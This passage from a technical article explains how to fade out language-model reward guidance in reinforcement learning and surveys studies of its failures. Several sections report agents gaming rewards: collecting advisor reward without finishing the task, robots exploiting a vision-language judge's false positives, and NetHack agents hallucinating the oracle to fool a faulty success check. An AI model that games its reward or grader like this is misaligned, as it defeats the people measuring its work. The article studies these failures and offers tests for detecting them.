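Only exploration can correct this. Suppose a Q-learning agent picks one of the two actions at random on 5% of steps, so it goes through the door about once every 40 steps. The first trip raises its estimated value for going through from 0 to 1, the second to 1.9 and the third to 2.7. If the trips came exactly 40 steps apart, the agent would start to prefer the door after about 180 steps, having made four trips.

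PPO can suffer from the same lag in a different way. It judges an action by adding up prediction errors from the current step and later ones:

advantage = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Each δ is one of these errors, and λ, which is set between 0 and 1, controls how much the later ones count. Just after the cut, the estimate for standing beside the door is still 20. Staying gives an error of 0 + 18 − 20 = −2, and going through gives 10 − 20 = −10. With λ at 0, PPO would treat going through as the worse action, although it is now the better one. With λ at 0.95, the weighted errors from a long stretch of staying add up to about −13.8, so PPO would correctly rate going through higher, at −10. But PPO learns this only if the agent sometimes goes through.

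### Old rewards in the replay buffer

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from experience collected by its current policy and then discards that experience. Off-policy algorithms, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines them, can also learn from data collected by other policies, including earlier versions of the agent. They usually keep this data in a replay buffer, where each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a replay buffer lets the agent learn from each step many times and makes training more stable because the data doesn't all come from adjacent moments.

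If the stored reward includes the advisor reward, it goes out of date whenever β changes. Suppose the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, all spent beside the door at β = 1, and the developer cuts β to 0. New steps have a reward of 0, but the old ones still have a reward of 2. If the agent samples the buffer at random, the average reward for staying falls to 1 only after 50,000 new steps. Until then, the agent's estimate of the value of staying tends towards a number above 10, however quickly it learns. With a linear schedule, the agent effectively trains on the average β over the last 100,000 steps, which lags the current β by 50,000 steps.

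Some agents sample the steps with the largest prediction errors more often. This does not solve the problem. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it changes how often the agent uses a step but not what the buffer holds for it.

Stale rewards do not always cause visible harm. *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) trained agents to control the traffic lights at 16 junctions. A language model periodically revised the extra reward, whose weight rose and fell with the difficulty of the traffic, between about 0.18 and 0.38. The training algorithm stored the combined reward in its buffer. Training did not collapse. Across four runs, these agents had an average return of 158.87, compared with 157.04 for agents without the language model's rewards, and their results varied less. The rewards may not account for all of the improvement,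 because the agents also had a second form of guidance from the language model.

### Changing the reward every episode

In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) found that training did collapse in one of their tasks. Their teams of three agents learned with QMIX, an off-policy algorithm that combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. For each task, the researchers designed five measures of the state, such as how close the agents were to their targets. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turned an operator's instruction into a weight from 0 to 5 for each measure. The weighted sum served as the potential for potential-based shaping, which added a reward only about 5% as large as the task reward.

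Each team trained for 100,000 episodes, with the latest 5,000 in its replay buffer. The researchers compared four conditions:

- No shaping.
- Dynamic: they queried the language model before every episode. The weights changed because the instruction changed during training and because the model's answers to the same instruction varied.
- Frozen: the weights stayed fixed within each phase of training and changed only between phases.
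- Smoothed: before each episode, the weights moved 20% of the way towards the language model's latest answer.

In Simple Spread, the agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, several agents must pick up a piece of food at the same time. SMAC 3m is a StarCraft II battle between two teams of three marines. The table gives average success or win rates over five runs.

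| Condition | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| Dynamic | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Frozen | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Keddouri and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the agents do without shaping. In the foraging task, agents without shaping almost never succeed, so even an unstable extra reward helps a lot. In Simple Spread, the agents can already learn from the task reward, and an unstable extra reward disrupts that learning. In the StarCraft task, there is little left to gain, and the dynamic rewards mainly make results less consistent. The researchers call these the essential, augmentative and supplementary regimes. They present the scheme as a hypothesis because they tested only one task in each regime, and the tasks also differ in length, reward and the kind of cooperation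 they need.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that changing potentials no longer cancel, that the buffer fills with outdated rewards, and that the reward changes faster than the value estimates can follow. They did not test these explanations separately. The first explanation fits their experiment poorly, because the weights changed only between episodes, so the potentials within each episode could still cancel.

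Outdated rewards are probably not the whole explanation either. With 20% smoothing, the weights complete 89% of a change within ten episodes, but rewards based on the old weights stay in the buffer for 5,000 episodes. The teams trained with smoothing still did best, which suggests that rapid changes between episodes did more harm than outdated rewards. The learning algorithm mattered too. When the researchers replaced QMIX with VDN, which adds the agents' estimates together, dynamic rewards gave 75.2% success in Simple Spread, compared with 80.0% without shaping, though this difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

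Smoothing does not reliably fix the problem. In single runs on Simple Spread, teams whose weights moved 20% or 50% of the way each episode finished with 86% and 85% success, respectively, but those whose weights moved 10% or 30% of the way finished with only 42% and 57.5%.

The researchers also took a trained team that succeeded 80% of the time in Simple Spread and trained it for another 5,000 episodes with new, fixed weights. They tried three sets of weights, and success fell to between 0% and 0.5% each time. A single late change may therefore be enough to destroy a working policy. But the researchers report no run that continued with the old weights, so restarting the training could itself have caused the damage.

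Annealing is usually gentler, because β moves in one direction and in small steps. But most advisor rewards are not potentials, and Wang and colleagues note that the theoretical results for changing potentials do not extend to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

### Keeping the learner up to date

The simplest remedy for stale rewards is to store the task reward and the advisor reward as two numbers. The agent then adds them only when it takes the step out of the buffer:

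reward = stored task reward + current β × stored advisor reward

This requires storing one extra number per step. In the door example, all 100,000 old steps would have a reward of 0 as soon as β reached 0, and the agent would only have to correct its value estimates. Learners with several objectives already store their rewards as a list of numbers. Keddouri and colleagues could have stored their five measures and recomputed the shaping reward under the latest weights. That would also have shown how much of the collapse came from stale rewards.

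If the advisor's judgements change as well as their weight, the stored advisor rewards also become outdated. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns its reward from human feedback, recomputes the reward for all past experience whenever it updates the reward model. This stabilised training and greatly improved performance. Recomputing is practical when a small network provides the reward, as in Müller and Kudenko's system, but it takes much more computation when every score needs a new query to a language model.

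The value estimates lag even with fresh rewards. Keeping separate estimates for the task and the advice, as Behboudian and colleagues do, removes this lag. In the door example, the combined estimate for staying would drop from 20 to 0 as soon as β reached 0.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, also keep the extra rewards separate from the task reward. They warn that an agent trained on the sum may not recognise that it has completed the task if the extra rewards are badly scaled or keep changing. Their algorithm copies the agent's policy and trains each copy for a few updates on a different extra reward. One network predicts a copy's extra reward, and another predicts its task reward. The algorithm then adjusts the original policy so that its copies will earn more task reward. It did better than the methods they compared it with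 on several sparse-reward tasks, although the extra rewards came from an exploration formula, not a language model.

Keeping separate estimates does not give the agent experience it lacks, so the agent needs to keep exploring while β falls and for some time afterwards. Many training programs reduce random exploration on a separate schedule. If that schedule ends before β has finished falling, the agent may have little chance of discovering that the best action has changed.

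Lowering the weight slowly also helps, but only in part. If β falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 10,000 updates, the estimate for staying settles at about 0.2 above its correct value, compared with 20 above it after a sudden cut. The agent's estimates still take about 100 updates after β passes 0.5 to reflect that staying has become the worse choice.

### After the guidance ends

Two studies of simulated cyber defence continued to track agents long after their language-model guidance ended. In the first, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), Tholl, Rivest and colleagues trained PPO agents to protect a network of 13 computers from an attacker. At each step, the agent chose an action such as isolating or restoring one of the computers. The guidance came from an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on cybersecurity text.

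The advice reached the agent through masking and an added loss, and did not change the reward. Masking reduces the probability of every action except the recommended one, so at first the agent almost always follows the advice. The loss changes the policy itself:

advice loss = −log(the agent's own probability of the recommended action)

The loss is 4.6 if the agent gives the recommended action a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Training reduces this loss along with PPO's own loss. Both forms of guidance began to fade after 32 episodes and ended at episode 64.

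From the start, the guided agents earned an average reward of about 55, compared with 25 for unguided agents. In the better of two versions, their reward was about 68 after the guidance ended. The unguided agents caught up at around episode 4,800, about 4,500 episodes after the guided ones had reached a good policy, so the guidance sped up learning without improving the final policy.

In the other version, the advisor recommended a single action instead of giving probabilities for all of them. After 80 episodes of training only on this advice, agents gave their top action a probability of 99.96%, compared with 54.86% for agents that had learned alone for 10,000 episodes. An agent this certain tries another action about once in 2,500 decisions, so it gets little evidence about whether that action would earn more. After the guidance ended, agents with single-action advice earned about 59 on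 average, and their results varied widely in later training.

Before using the language model, Tholl and colleagues had tried other combinations with a trained reinforcement-learning agent as the advisor. When they combined masking with a hint in the agent's input, but no added loss, performance improved at first, then fell below that of agents with no advisor after the masking faded. Masking controls the agent's actions but doesn't directly train its policy to choose them.

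Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, studied when an agent can safely lose this kind of help. They added a second output layer to the agent's network that adjusted its actions during training, then removed the layer at the end. If the main layer could exactly reproduce the adjustment, training gradually transferred it there, and removing the second layer barely lowered performance on 20 tasks. If it could not, removal lowered the normalised return by 0.44 to 0.78, on a scale where scores usually lie between 0 and 1. The second layer learned along with the agent and had no outside advisor, but developers can use the same check for masking by regularly testing the agent with and without the help and removing it once the gap closes.

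The second cyber-defence study, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2026), shows that a policy can get worse even after it has learned the advice. It used a better prompt, with which the language model itself earned an average reward of about 70. One group of agents learned only from the advice, through masking and the added loss. They stopped learning after 240 episodes and kept performing at the advisor's level. Another group learned from the same loss, but its influence gradually faded while the agents went on learning from the environment's reward. These agents started about as well, then got worse until they were no better than agents that never had an advisor.

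Tholl and colleagues suggest that the environment's reward favours a different policy from the advisor's. This does not fully explain the result, because they measured performance by that same reward. Agents that already earned about 70 moved to a policy that earned less, so PPO failed to preserve the better policy.

A lag in the value estimates could cause such a failure, and the researchers aimed several of their seven remedies at it. They gave the value network extra training, made it learn more from recommended actions, or started it from a network trained for 10,000 episodes. Performance fell at about the same rate in all three cases. The third test is inconclusive because the pretrained network had learned to predict the rewards of an unguided agent, which behaves differently. Lower learning rates and a slower fade delayed the decline without preventing it. When the researchers stopped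 the value network from learning, performance dropped sharply. Using the advisor's full set of probabilities helped after the guidance ended, but the agents still did not return to the advisor's level.

Since the reward never changed in these experiments, the agents had no advisor bonus to remove from their value estimates. An agent with an annealed reward could lose a good policy in the same way and would also have to relearn its estimates. Pham and colleagues show that PPO also passes a bonus back to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ per step. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, those weights add up to nearly 17 over a long run of steps. An added loss instead acts directly on the agent's choice in the state where the advisor gave its advice.

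The early gains may not carry over to rewards either. One combination in the 2025 study showed the agent the recommendation in its input and added an annealed reward. The agent earned an extra 2.5 for choosing the recommended action, or 1 for choosing the right computer, and these amounts shrank by 10% every eight episodes. It showed no early improvement, even though the advisor was an agent already trained on the same task. An earlier comparison by the same group had also found no noticeable benefit from the reward alone. A likely reason is that the agent had to choose a recommended action by chance before it could earn the bonus, whereas masking made it follow the advice from the first episode.

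## How agents overfit to the advisor's rules of thumb

An agent can also follow its advisor too closely. A language model's judgements are mostly rules of thumb, such as that keys are worth picking up or that a lifted object is nearly in place, and they help only as long as following them leads towards the goal. An agent has overfitted to these rules when it keeps doing things that the advisor rewards but that don't help with the task. The term comes from machine learning more generally, where a model overfits if it learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

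Overfitting takes four forms. The agent may collect the advisor reward instead of finishing the task, or it may exploit the advisor's mistakes. Two rewards that each seem reasonable may combine badly. The advice may also leave the agent with too little experience of part of the environment to discover a better policy. Annealing helps with some of these much more than with others.

### Collecting the reward instead of finishing

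An advisor can cause trouble even when its advice is correct. In the DoorKey example, the agent keeps dropping the key to earn the reward for picking it up again.

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, studied this problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fends off zombies, and can unlock 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting iron. In their system, DLLM, a language model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and belongings every ten steps and suggests five goals. The agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises inside it in imagined runs of 15 steps. When a predicted event closely matches a goal, the agent earns:

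advisor reward = α × similarity × novelty of the goal

The scale α is normally 1, and each goal counts only once per imagined run. DLLM uses random network distillation to measure how novel the text of a goal is. This novelty shrinks as the language model keeps suggesting the goal, whether or not the agent has achieved it. The system also subtracts a running average, so a very familiar goal can have a negative reward. DLLM therefore has a kind of annealing for each goal, but no schedule that lowers α.

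With GPT-4 as the advisor, DLLM reached a Crafter score of 26.4 after a million steps, compared with 21.8 for the best of the other trained agents. Liu, Huan and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. Performance fell slightly when they halved α and drastically when they doubled it. When they stopped the novelty from shrinking, so that each goal kept a constant reward, agents did slightly better early on and much worse later. Performance also fell sharply when agents could earn the reward for the same goal several times in one run.

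The constant reward probably helped at first because the simple goals were also the first steps of the task. Once the agent had mastered them, the remaining achievements required long chains of actions, while repeating a simple goal still earned the same reward. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the failure at α = 2 to the agent pursuing the advisor's reward instead of the game's. Falling scores alone don't prove this, because an oversized reward can also make value estimates unstable.

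Correct, easy goals may cause more overfitting than impossible ones, because an agent can't earn much reward by repeating something it cannot do. About 39% of GPT-4's suggestions did not suit the agent's current situation, and 11% were impossible anywhere in the game. The figures for GPT-3.5 were lower, at 21% and 8%, yet agents advised by GPT-4 did slightly better. GPT-4 suggested more than twice as many goals that were both feasible and new.

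Motif also depends on reducing the reward for repeated messages. It divides a message's score by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons they had no controls for. With the division, a message with a score of 2 gives rewards of 2, 0.25 and 0.07 on its first three appearances, and no more than about 2.4 in total, however often the agent repeats it.

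### Exploiting the advisor's mistakes

If the advisor mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one, the agent can learn to cause that mistake. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) showed this with simulated robot arms in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. At the end of each episode, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters judged from a video and the written instruction whether the robot had succeeded. The robot received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

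In one task, the robot had to fit a nut onto a peg. Over five runs, the average reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, so every reward was a false positive. The model often signaled success too early, for instance when the robot had picked up an object but not yet put it in place.

For another task, moving a can, the researchers measured the model's error rate on clips from three successful demonstrations. Each clip ran from the start of a demonstration to one of several stopping points. The model correctly labelled every clip that ended in success, but it also labelled 26.1% of the clips that stopped too soon as successful. The error rate during training can be much higher, as it was with the nut.

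To reduce these errors, the researchers had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, keeping a new version only if it improved this score:

score = share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

The original instruction for the can scores 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best rewrite, the model recognised every failure but only 68.8% of successes, which gives 1.007. The researchers accepted that the robot would miss almost a third of the rewards it deserved in order to remove the false ones. The risk of this weighting is that an instruction that makes the model always answer no scores 1.00. The search rarely recovered once it had found such an instruction, so the researchers ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result.

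The new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% in simulation. On a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction. This rate matched that of a robot trained with a hand-defined check, though each method had only three runs. Since the robot and the learning algorithm stayed the same, false positives must have caused much of the earlier failure.

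Gumbsch and colleagues did not use a task reward alongside the advisor's. If they had, the effect of the same mistake would have depended on the robot's skill. Suppose lifting the can and holding it always earns a false reward of β, while placing it correctly earns 1 + β. An attempt to place it succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing. Holding the can is then the better choice whenever:

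β > p / (1 − p)

A robot that succeeds in 10% of its attempts to place the can does better by holding it as long as β is above 0.11, while one that succeeds half the time does better by trying to place it whenever β is below 1. Unfortunately, β is usually highest at the start of training, when the robot is least skilled.

An advisor with a consistent bias can do similar damage. In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) trained agents in simulated highway driving with feedback from rule-based programs that stood in for human advisors. When the feedback put too much weight on caution, the average reward per episode fell from 28.5 to 7.0. The programs' biases were deliberate, so the result does not show how often language models make such errors.

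### Two rewards that combine badly

Motif's agents trained with both rewards succeeded at NetHack's oracle task 30% of the time, mostly by hallucinating the oracle. Klissarov and colleagues found that these agents almost never went past the first level, although the oracle lives much deeper in the dungeon.

Instead, the agents survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it and ate its corpse. While a player hallucinates, monsters look like other characters in the game. The agents then stopped attacking and waited near a monster. If it appeared as the oracle, the program that checks for success recorded the task as complete.

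Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce bad behaviour when combined. Agents trained only on the task reward never discovered the trick. The advisor reward taught agents to fight and stay alive, which they had to do to find a yellow mold. It may also have encouraged them to eat corpses, since two of the highest-scoring messages were prompts about whether to eat one.

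The agents were using skills learned from the advisor reward to exploit a faulty success check. They were not giving up the task reward to earn more from the advisor, since one success was worth 500 (a reward of 50 with a weight of 10), while a message with a score of 2 was worth only 0.2 (with a weight of 0.1).

This makes the case different from that of the robot that lifted a can to earn a false reward. The task reward had a flaw from the start, but agents trained on it alone lacked the skill to exploit it. A developer who tested the two rewards separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

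### Experience the agent never had

Advice affects which parts of the environment an agent visits, and the agent can learn only from what it has seen. Suppose the wall in a DoorKey puzzle also has a gap, which is a shorter way to the goal, but the advisor rewards only progress with the key and the door. The agent learns the longer route. When the developer then lowers β to zero, the agent optimises the right reward, but all its successful episodes so far have used the door.

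Suppose also that reaching the gap takes five specific moves away from the usual route, and that at each point the agent's preferred action would take it back. If the agent picks one of its seven actions at random on 5% of steps, it has a 1 in 140 chance of making each move and will make all five in a row about once in 54 billion attempts. An untrained agent, which chooses every action at random, would do so about once in 17,000 attempts.

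The advice in this example is correct, and the task return looks normal because the agent reaches the goal every time. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing the agent with one that knows the shorter route. Strong guidance makes the problem more likely. For instance, Tholl and colleagues' agents hardly ever tried a second option after training on single-action advice.

### A shortcut that was missing from the search

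Developers can have the same problem when they choose a reward. A reward may look reliable because they tested it only in environments where nothing could go wrong.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested this without a language model. Each candidate reward was a set of twelve numbers that determined how much the agent earned for four kinds of event, and how soon it could earn each reward again. The events were seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or box. An evolutionary algorithm tried 120 candidates, and a random search tried another 120. Metoyer trained PPO agents with each candidate on 8×8 DoorKey and on UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and fetch a box from the next room.

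The reward selected by the evolutionary search mainly encouraged the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening of a door or box in each episode, along with new views. In one set of 20 DoorKey runs with this reward, every run solved the puzzle, and the success rate averaged 83% over the whole of training. With the task reward alone, 8 of 20 runs solved it, and the average was 29%.

Metoyer then trained new agents with the selected reward in a version of DoorKey that contained a shortcut. An extra action, absent during the search, let the agent collect the additional reward without causing any of the events that normally earned it. Learning collapsed, as Metoyer had publicly predicted before running the test. The average success rate fell to 14%, and only 4 of 20 runs solved the puzzle. The average additional reward per episode, however, rose from 0.592 to 0.637, close to the maximum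 of 0.640. Agents trained on the task reward alone had done better at the task, although those runs used different random seeds.

Solving the puzzle was still worthwhile because the additional reward had a fixed maximum per episode, so an agent could have collected it through the shortcut and then earned the task reward too. Late in training, the agents chose the shortcut on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random. A likely explanation for the collapse is that the shortcut used up the reward that would otherwise have led agents to the key and the door. This doesn't fully explain why they did worse than agents that had never received such guidance.

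Eureka and MLREF also choose rewards by training agents with them, although a language model writes the candidates. They probably have the same limitation, because a search can reject a reward only for failures that occur in its own test environments.

### What annealing can repair

None of these studies reduced an overall advisor weight to zero. Motif's agents and Metoyer's agents had fixed weights, DLLM faded the reward for each goal separately, and Gumbsch and colleagues' robots had no task reward to learn from if the advisor's reward were removed. The case for annealing therefore rests mainly on how it changes the agent's incentives.

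Annealing should help most when the agent collects the advisor reward instead of finishing the task, or exploits a false positive, because neither behaviour earns anything once β is zero. The DLLM experiments support this, since agents whose goal rewards never faded fell behind late in training. The agent may still need time and exploration to unlearn the old behaviour.

Annealing would not remove the incentive to hallucinate the oracle, because doing so earns the task reward. Each false success would still be worth 500 at β = 0. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to correct the success check.

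Annealing could also remove a useful restraint. A NetHack player starts with a pet. Killing it earns points immediately and stops it from later killing monsters that the player could have killed for points. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained only on Motif's reward, though that rate varied widely between runs. An agent that trained on both rewards and then lost the advisor reward would finish training with a stronger incentive to kill the pet. If people want the agent to spare the pet, they need to include this in the task reward.

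Missing experience is harder to repair because lowering β gives the agent no new data. This matters less when the agent can easily gather the data itself. Kadkol and Wong (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* that agents can recover from bad advice on easy tasks but not always on harder ones.

In one system, a language model writes a short program that recommends actions. A Q-learning agent with a neural network first trains on the program's successful episodes. It then follows the program on 25% of steps and acts at random on another 25%, with both rates falling to 2.5% over the first fifth of training. The advice affects the agent's actions and early experience but not its reward, and it never disappears completely.

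To compare good and bad advice, Kadkol and Wong wrote three programs by hand, imitating the range of quality they had seen from language models. The worst one reacted only to the square directly ahead and did not track whether the agent was holding the key. The middle one carried out the steps in the right order, and the best one could also steer towards objects.

On two easier tasks, crossing an empty room and unlocking a door, agents with any of the three programs reached similar returns within a million steps. On UnlockPickup, agents with the worst program earned almost nothing for the first 500,000 steps and then levelled off at a return of about 0.1. Those with the other two programs started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

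The results on the easier tasks suggest that bad advice doesn't always leave lasting damage. In UnlockPickup, some agents may never have gathered the experience they needed, but the result doesn't show that the advice caused this. In a separate comparison, agents with no advice also stayed near zero on this puzzle for most of training, so the worst program may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

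A more controlled experiment started with an optimal program for UnlockPickup and replaced one or two of its skills with random actions. Agents that first trained on the program's actions began well, but their returns fell to near zero between 500,000 and one million steps. With one faulty skill, returns recovered to only about 0.4–0.7 by two million steps.

Kadkol and Wong avoided the collapse with another method, which teaches the agent which states are promising but not which actions to take. They trained a network to imitate the program, measured the network's returns from different states, and used these to set the agent's initial value estimates. All actions in a state began with the same estimate, much as if they had used the advice as a potential. With one faulty skill, most agents reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

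The hardest single fault for agents to overcome was in finding the box. The program with this fault earned a return of only about 0.2 by itself, but agents trained with it came close to the other agents' returns near the end of training. When the program could find neither the door nor the box, agents levelled off at around 0.6. An agent can therefore learn a skill that its advisor lacks, though some skills take longer than others.

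Random actions are a mild form of bad advice, however, because they still take the agent to new places. Advice that consistently kept the agent out of the second room would be a harder test. The agent could recover only by exploring the room after the advice had faded, or by learning from another agent that had been there.

### Tests for overfitting

The simplest test for overfitting is to plot the task return and the advisor return separately. The advisor return should be unweighted, because the weighted version falls with β even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. An advisor return that rises first is normal. The warning sign is an advisor return that stays high or keeps rising while the task return remains low or falls. Gumbsch and colleagues' robots and Metoyer's agents with the shortcut showed this pattern.

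The oracle trick would not have shown up in these plots, because the hallucinating agents also earned the task reward. To detect it, the developer needs another measure of success, such as how deep the agent went into the dungeon, and should also watch some episodes.

Another test is to evaluate the agent with the advisor turned off. If the advisor gives hints or restricts the agent's actions, a large drop in task return means the agent still depends on it. If the advisor only provides a reward, turning it off during evaluation has no effect, so the developer can instead make two copies of the agent and continue training both, one with the advisor reward and one without. If the copy without it achieves a higher task return, the advisor reward was limiting the agent's performance. If both copies stay at the same low return while agents trained in other ways do better, missing experience is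 a more likely cause.

The developer should also train agents without advice for the same number of environment steps, using several random seeds. If the guided agents lead early, that shows only that advice sped up learning. If they finish with a lower task return than the unguided agents, the advice has probably done lasting harm. The comparison is less informative on hard tasks such as UnlockPickup, where unguided agents' returns stay near zero and even badly overfitted agents can look successful.

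Changing the prompt or the advisor shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on details that should not matter. Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's prompt, asking the language model to comment on uncertainty and replacing "descriptions" with "messages". With the new reward, agents learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the oracle, as intended. A large change in behaviour after a rewording that preserves the meaning is a sign of overfitting, provided it exceeds the normal variation between runs.

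Gumbsch and colleagues' rewritten instructions would be worth testing in this way with a different vision-language model. Some of the instructions included descriptions that were wrong but suited the original model, such as calling a blue stick red, and another model might judge the same video differently.

Researchers can also give an agent deliberately uninformative advice to test whether the content of the advice matters. When Liu and colleagues had the language model suggest goals without any information about the agent's situation, DLLM's performance fell considerably. The original agents had therefore benefited from relevant advice and not just from an extra reward.

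The most direct test for overfitting is to change the environment so that the advisor's rule of thumb is wrong. In DoorKey, a developer could leave the door open so that the agent doesn't need the key. A guided agent that still fetches the key may have learned the rule instead of the task, but an unguided agent that had never seen an open door might fetch it too. The result counts as overfitting to the advisor only if guided agents fetch the key more often than unguided agents with similar success on the original puzzle.

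Metoyer tested the reward by training new agents with it in the changed environment, whereas running a finished agent there tests that agent's policy. A reward that passes one such test can still fail another. The selected reward also helped on a puzzle that the search had never used, where the agent had to find a key in a side room and open a locked door. Average success over training was 46%, compared with less than 1% for the task reward alone. A hand-made reward for the relevant key and door events reached 77%. The puzzle had a new layout but no shortcut, so success there did not predict the later collapse.

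## Annealed guidance when the agent is itself a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the rewards can be just as sparse. In a typical task, the model is the agent. It receives a maths problem and writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each choice of token counting as an action. A program then compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a task reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A solution can be thousands of tokens long, and this reward is the only feedback the model receives on it.

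A second language model can give more frequent guidance, either as a judge that scores steps of the solution or as a teacher that supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token. Developers can anneal either kind of guidance because the program still checks the answers after the guidance ends.

### The combined objective

Most of the systems described here build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works without value estimates. For each problem, the agent writes a group of solutions, often eight, and GRPO calculates:

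outcome advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If one of eight solutions is correct, its tokens get about 2.5 and the tokens in the other seven get about −0.35. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the problem, much like an agent in DoorKey that has never reached the goal.

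With a second model, each token can have its own advantage:

token advantage = outcome advantage + β × guidance for that token

Developers anneal the weight β. With a judge, the guidance is the score for the step that contains the token. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists external judges and learned critics among the existing ways to credit single steps in long tasks, but notes that they usually need extra supervision. The schedule tests described below use teachers or hints, so they are only indirect evidence about fading out a judge.

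With a teacher, the guidance is:

log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(agent's probability of the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the agent gives it 10%, the agent's reward for writing that token is 1.39. If the teacher gives it 1% and the agent gives it 50%, the reward is −3.91. Training on this reward alone is called on-policy distillation, and the agent does best by copying the teacher's probabilities exactly. The outcome advantage rewards departures from the teacher that produce more correct answers.

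### Why a teacher's scores can fail

*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a teacher gives large penalties much more often than large rewards. The agent earns a large reward only when it writes a token to which it gives a much lower probability than the teacher does. If the teacher gives a token 50% and the agent gives it 1%, the token earns 3.91, but the agent will write it only once in a hundred attempts. Large penalties fall on tokens to which the agent gives a high probability, so it writes them often. A penalty also doesn't show which token would have been better.

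Liu and colleagues tested this with a small maths model (1.5 billion parameters) as the agent. When the teacher was a larger model from the same family, training was stable. When the teacher was a newer model with a different style of reasoning, the agent's responses grew from about 1,200 tokens to the limit of 8,192 within 55 steps. The responses grew this way with all three methods they tried for calculating the teacher's signal.

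Their own method, TGPO, uses imitation instead. The agent still writes the solution, but at each position the teacher predicts the most likely next token from the text so far. Training then reduces a guidance loss, the same one used for Tholl and colleagues' cyber-defence agents, with the teacher's token as the recommended action.

The full objective is the GRPO objective minus w times the guidance loss, where w is the annealed weight. Liu and colleagues used a loss for the guidance instead of a reward because GRPO adjusts the probability of the token the agent wrote, while the teacher's advice is often about a different token.

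### Four schedules for one teacher

Liu and colleagues compared four schedules over 300 training steps:

| Schedule | Starting weight | Decrease per step | Reaches zero | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | 0 | Never | Competitive at first, then levelled off early |
| Aggressive | 0.02 | 0.0001 | Step 200 | Low early in training |
| To the last step | 0.002 | About 0.0000067 | Step 300 | Lower than with the step-200 schedule |
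| To step 200 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | Step 200 | Highest at the end |

They conclude that overly strong guidance limits exploration early on, and that guidance that never fades prevents the agent from improving on the task reward later. Since stopping the guidance at step 200 worked better than stopping it at step 300, they also argue that the agent needs a period of training on the task reward alone. Bansal and colleagues' wrestling robots also had such a period, but it took up most of their training.

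The test supports this argument less firmly than it appears to. The "aggressive" schedule reaches zero at the same step as the best one but starts ten times higher, so it tests the strength of the guidance more than the speed of its removal. The best schedule also gave the least guidance overall. Summed over all steps, the weights are about 0.2 for the best schedule, 0.3 for the one that ends at step 300, 0.6 for the constant weight and 2 for the aggressive schedule. An agent with a smaller constant weight might have done equally well. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to keep the total weight fixed and vary only the stopping point.

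They compared the four schedules by training reward, but also reported test scores for two of them, using an agent with 7 billion parameters. On six maths benchmarks, the agent averaged 45.6% with the best schedule, 44.1% with the constant weight and 43.4% with no teacher, so annealing accounts for 1.5 of the 2.2 points gained. On three benchmarks outside maths, the averages were 56.8%, 56.0% and 52.1% in the same order, so having a teacher at all accounts for 3.9 of the 4.7 points gained.

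Another method in the comparison combined the task reward with a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, computed from the same log probabilities as the reward above. It scored 41.7% on the maths benchmarks, lower than training without a teacher.

### From teacher to reward in multi-turn tasks

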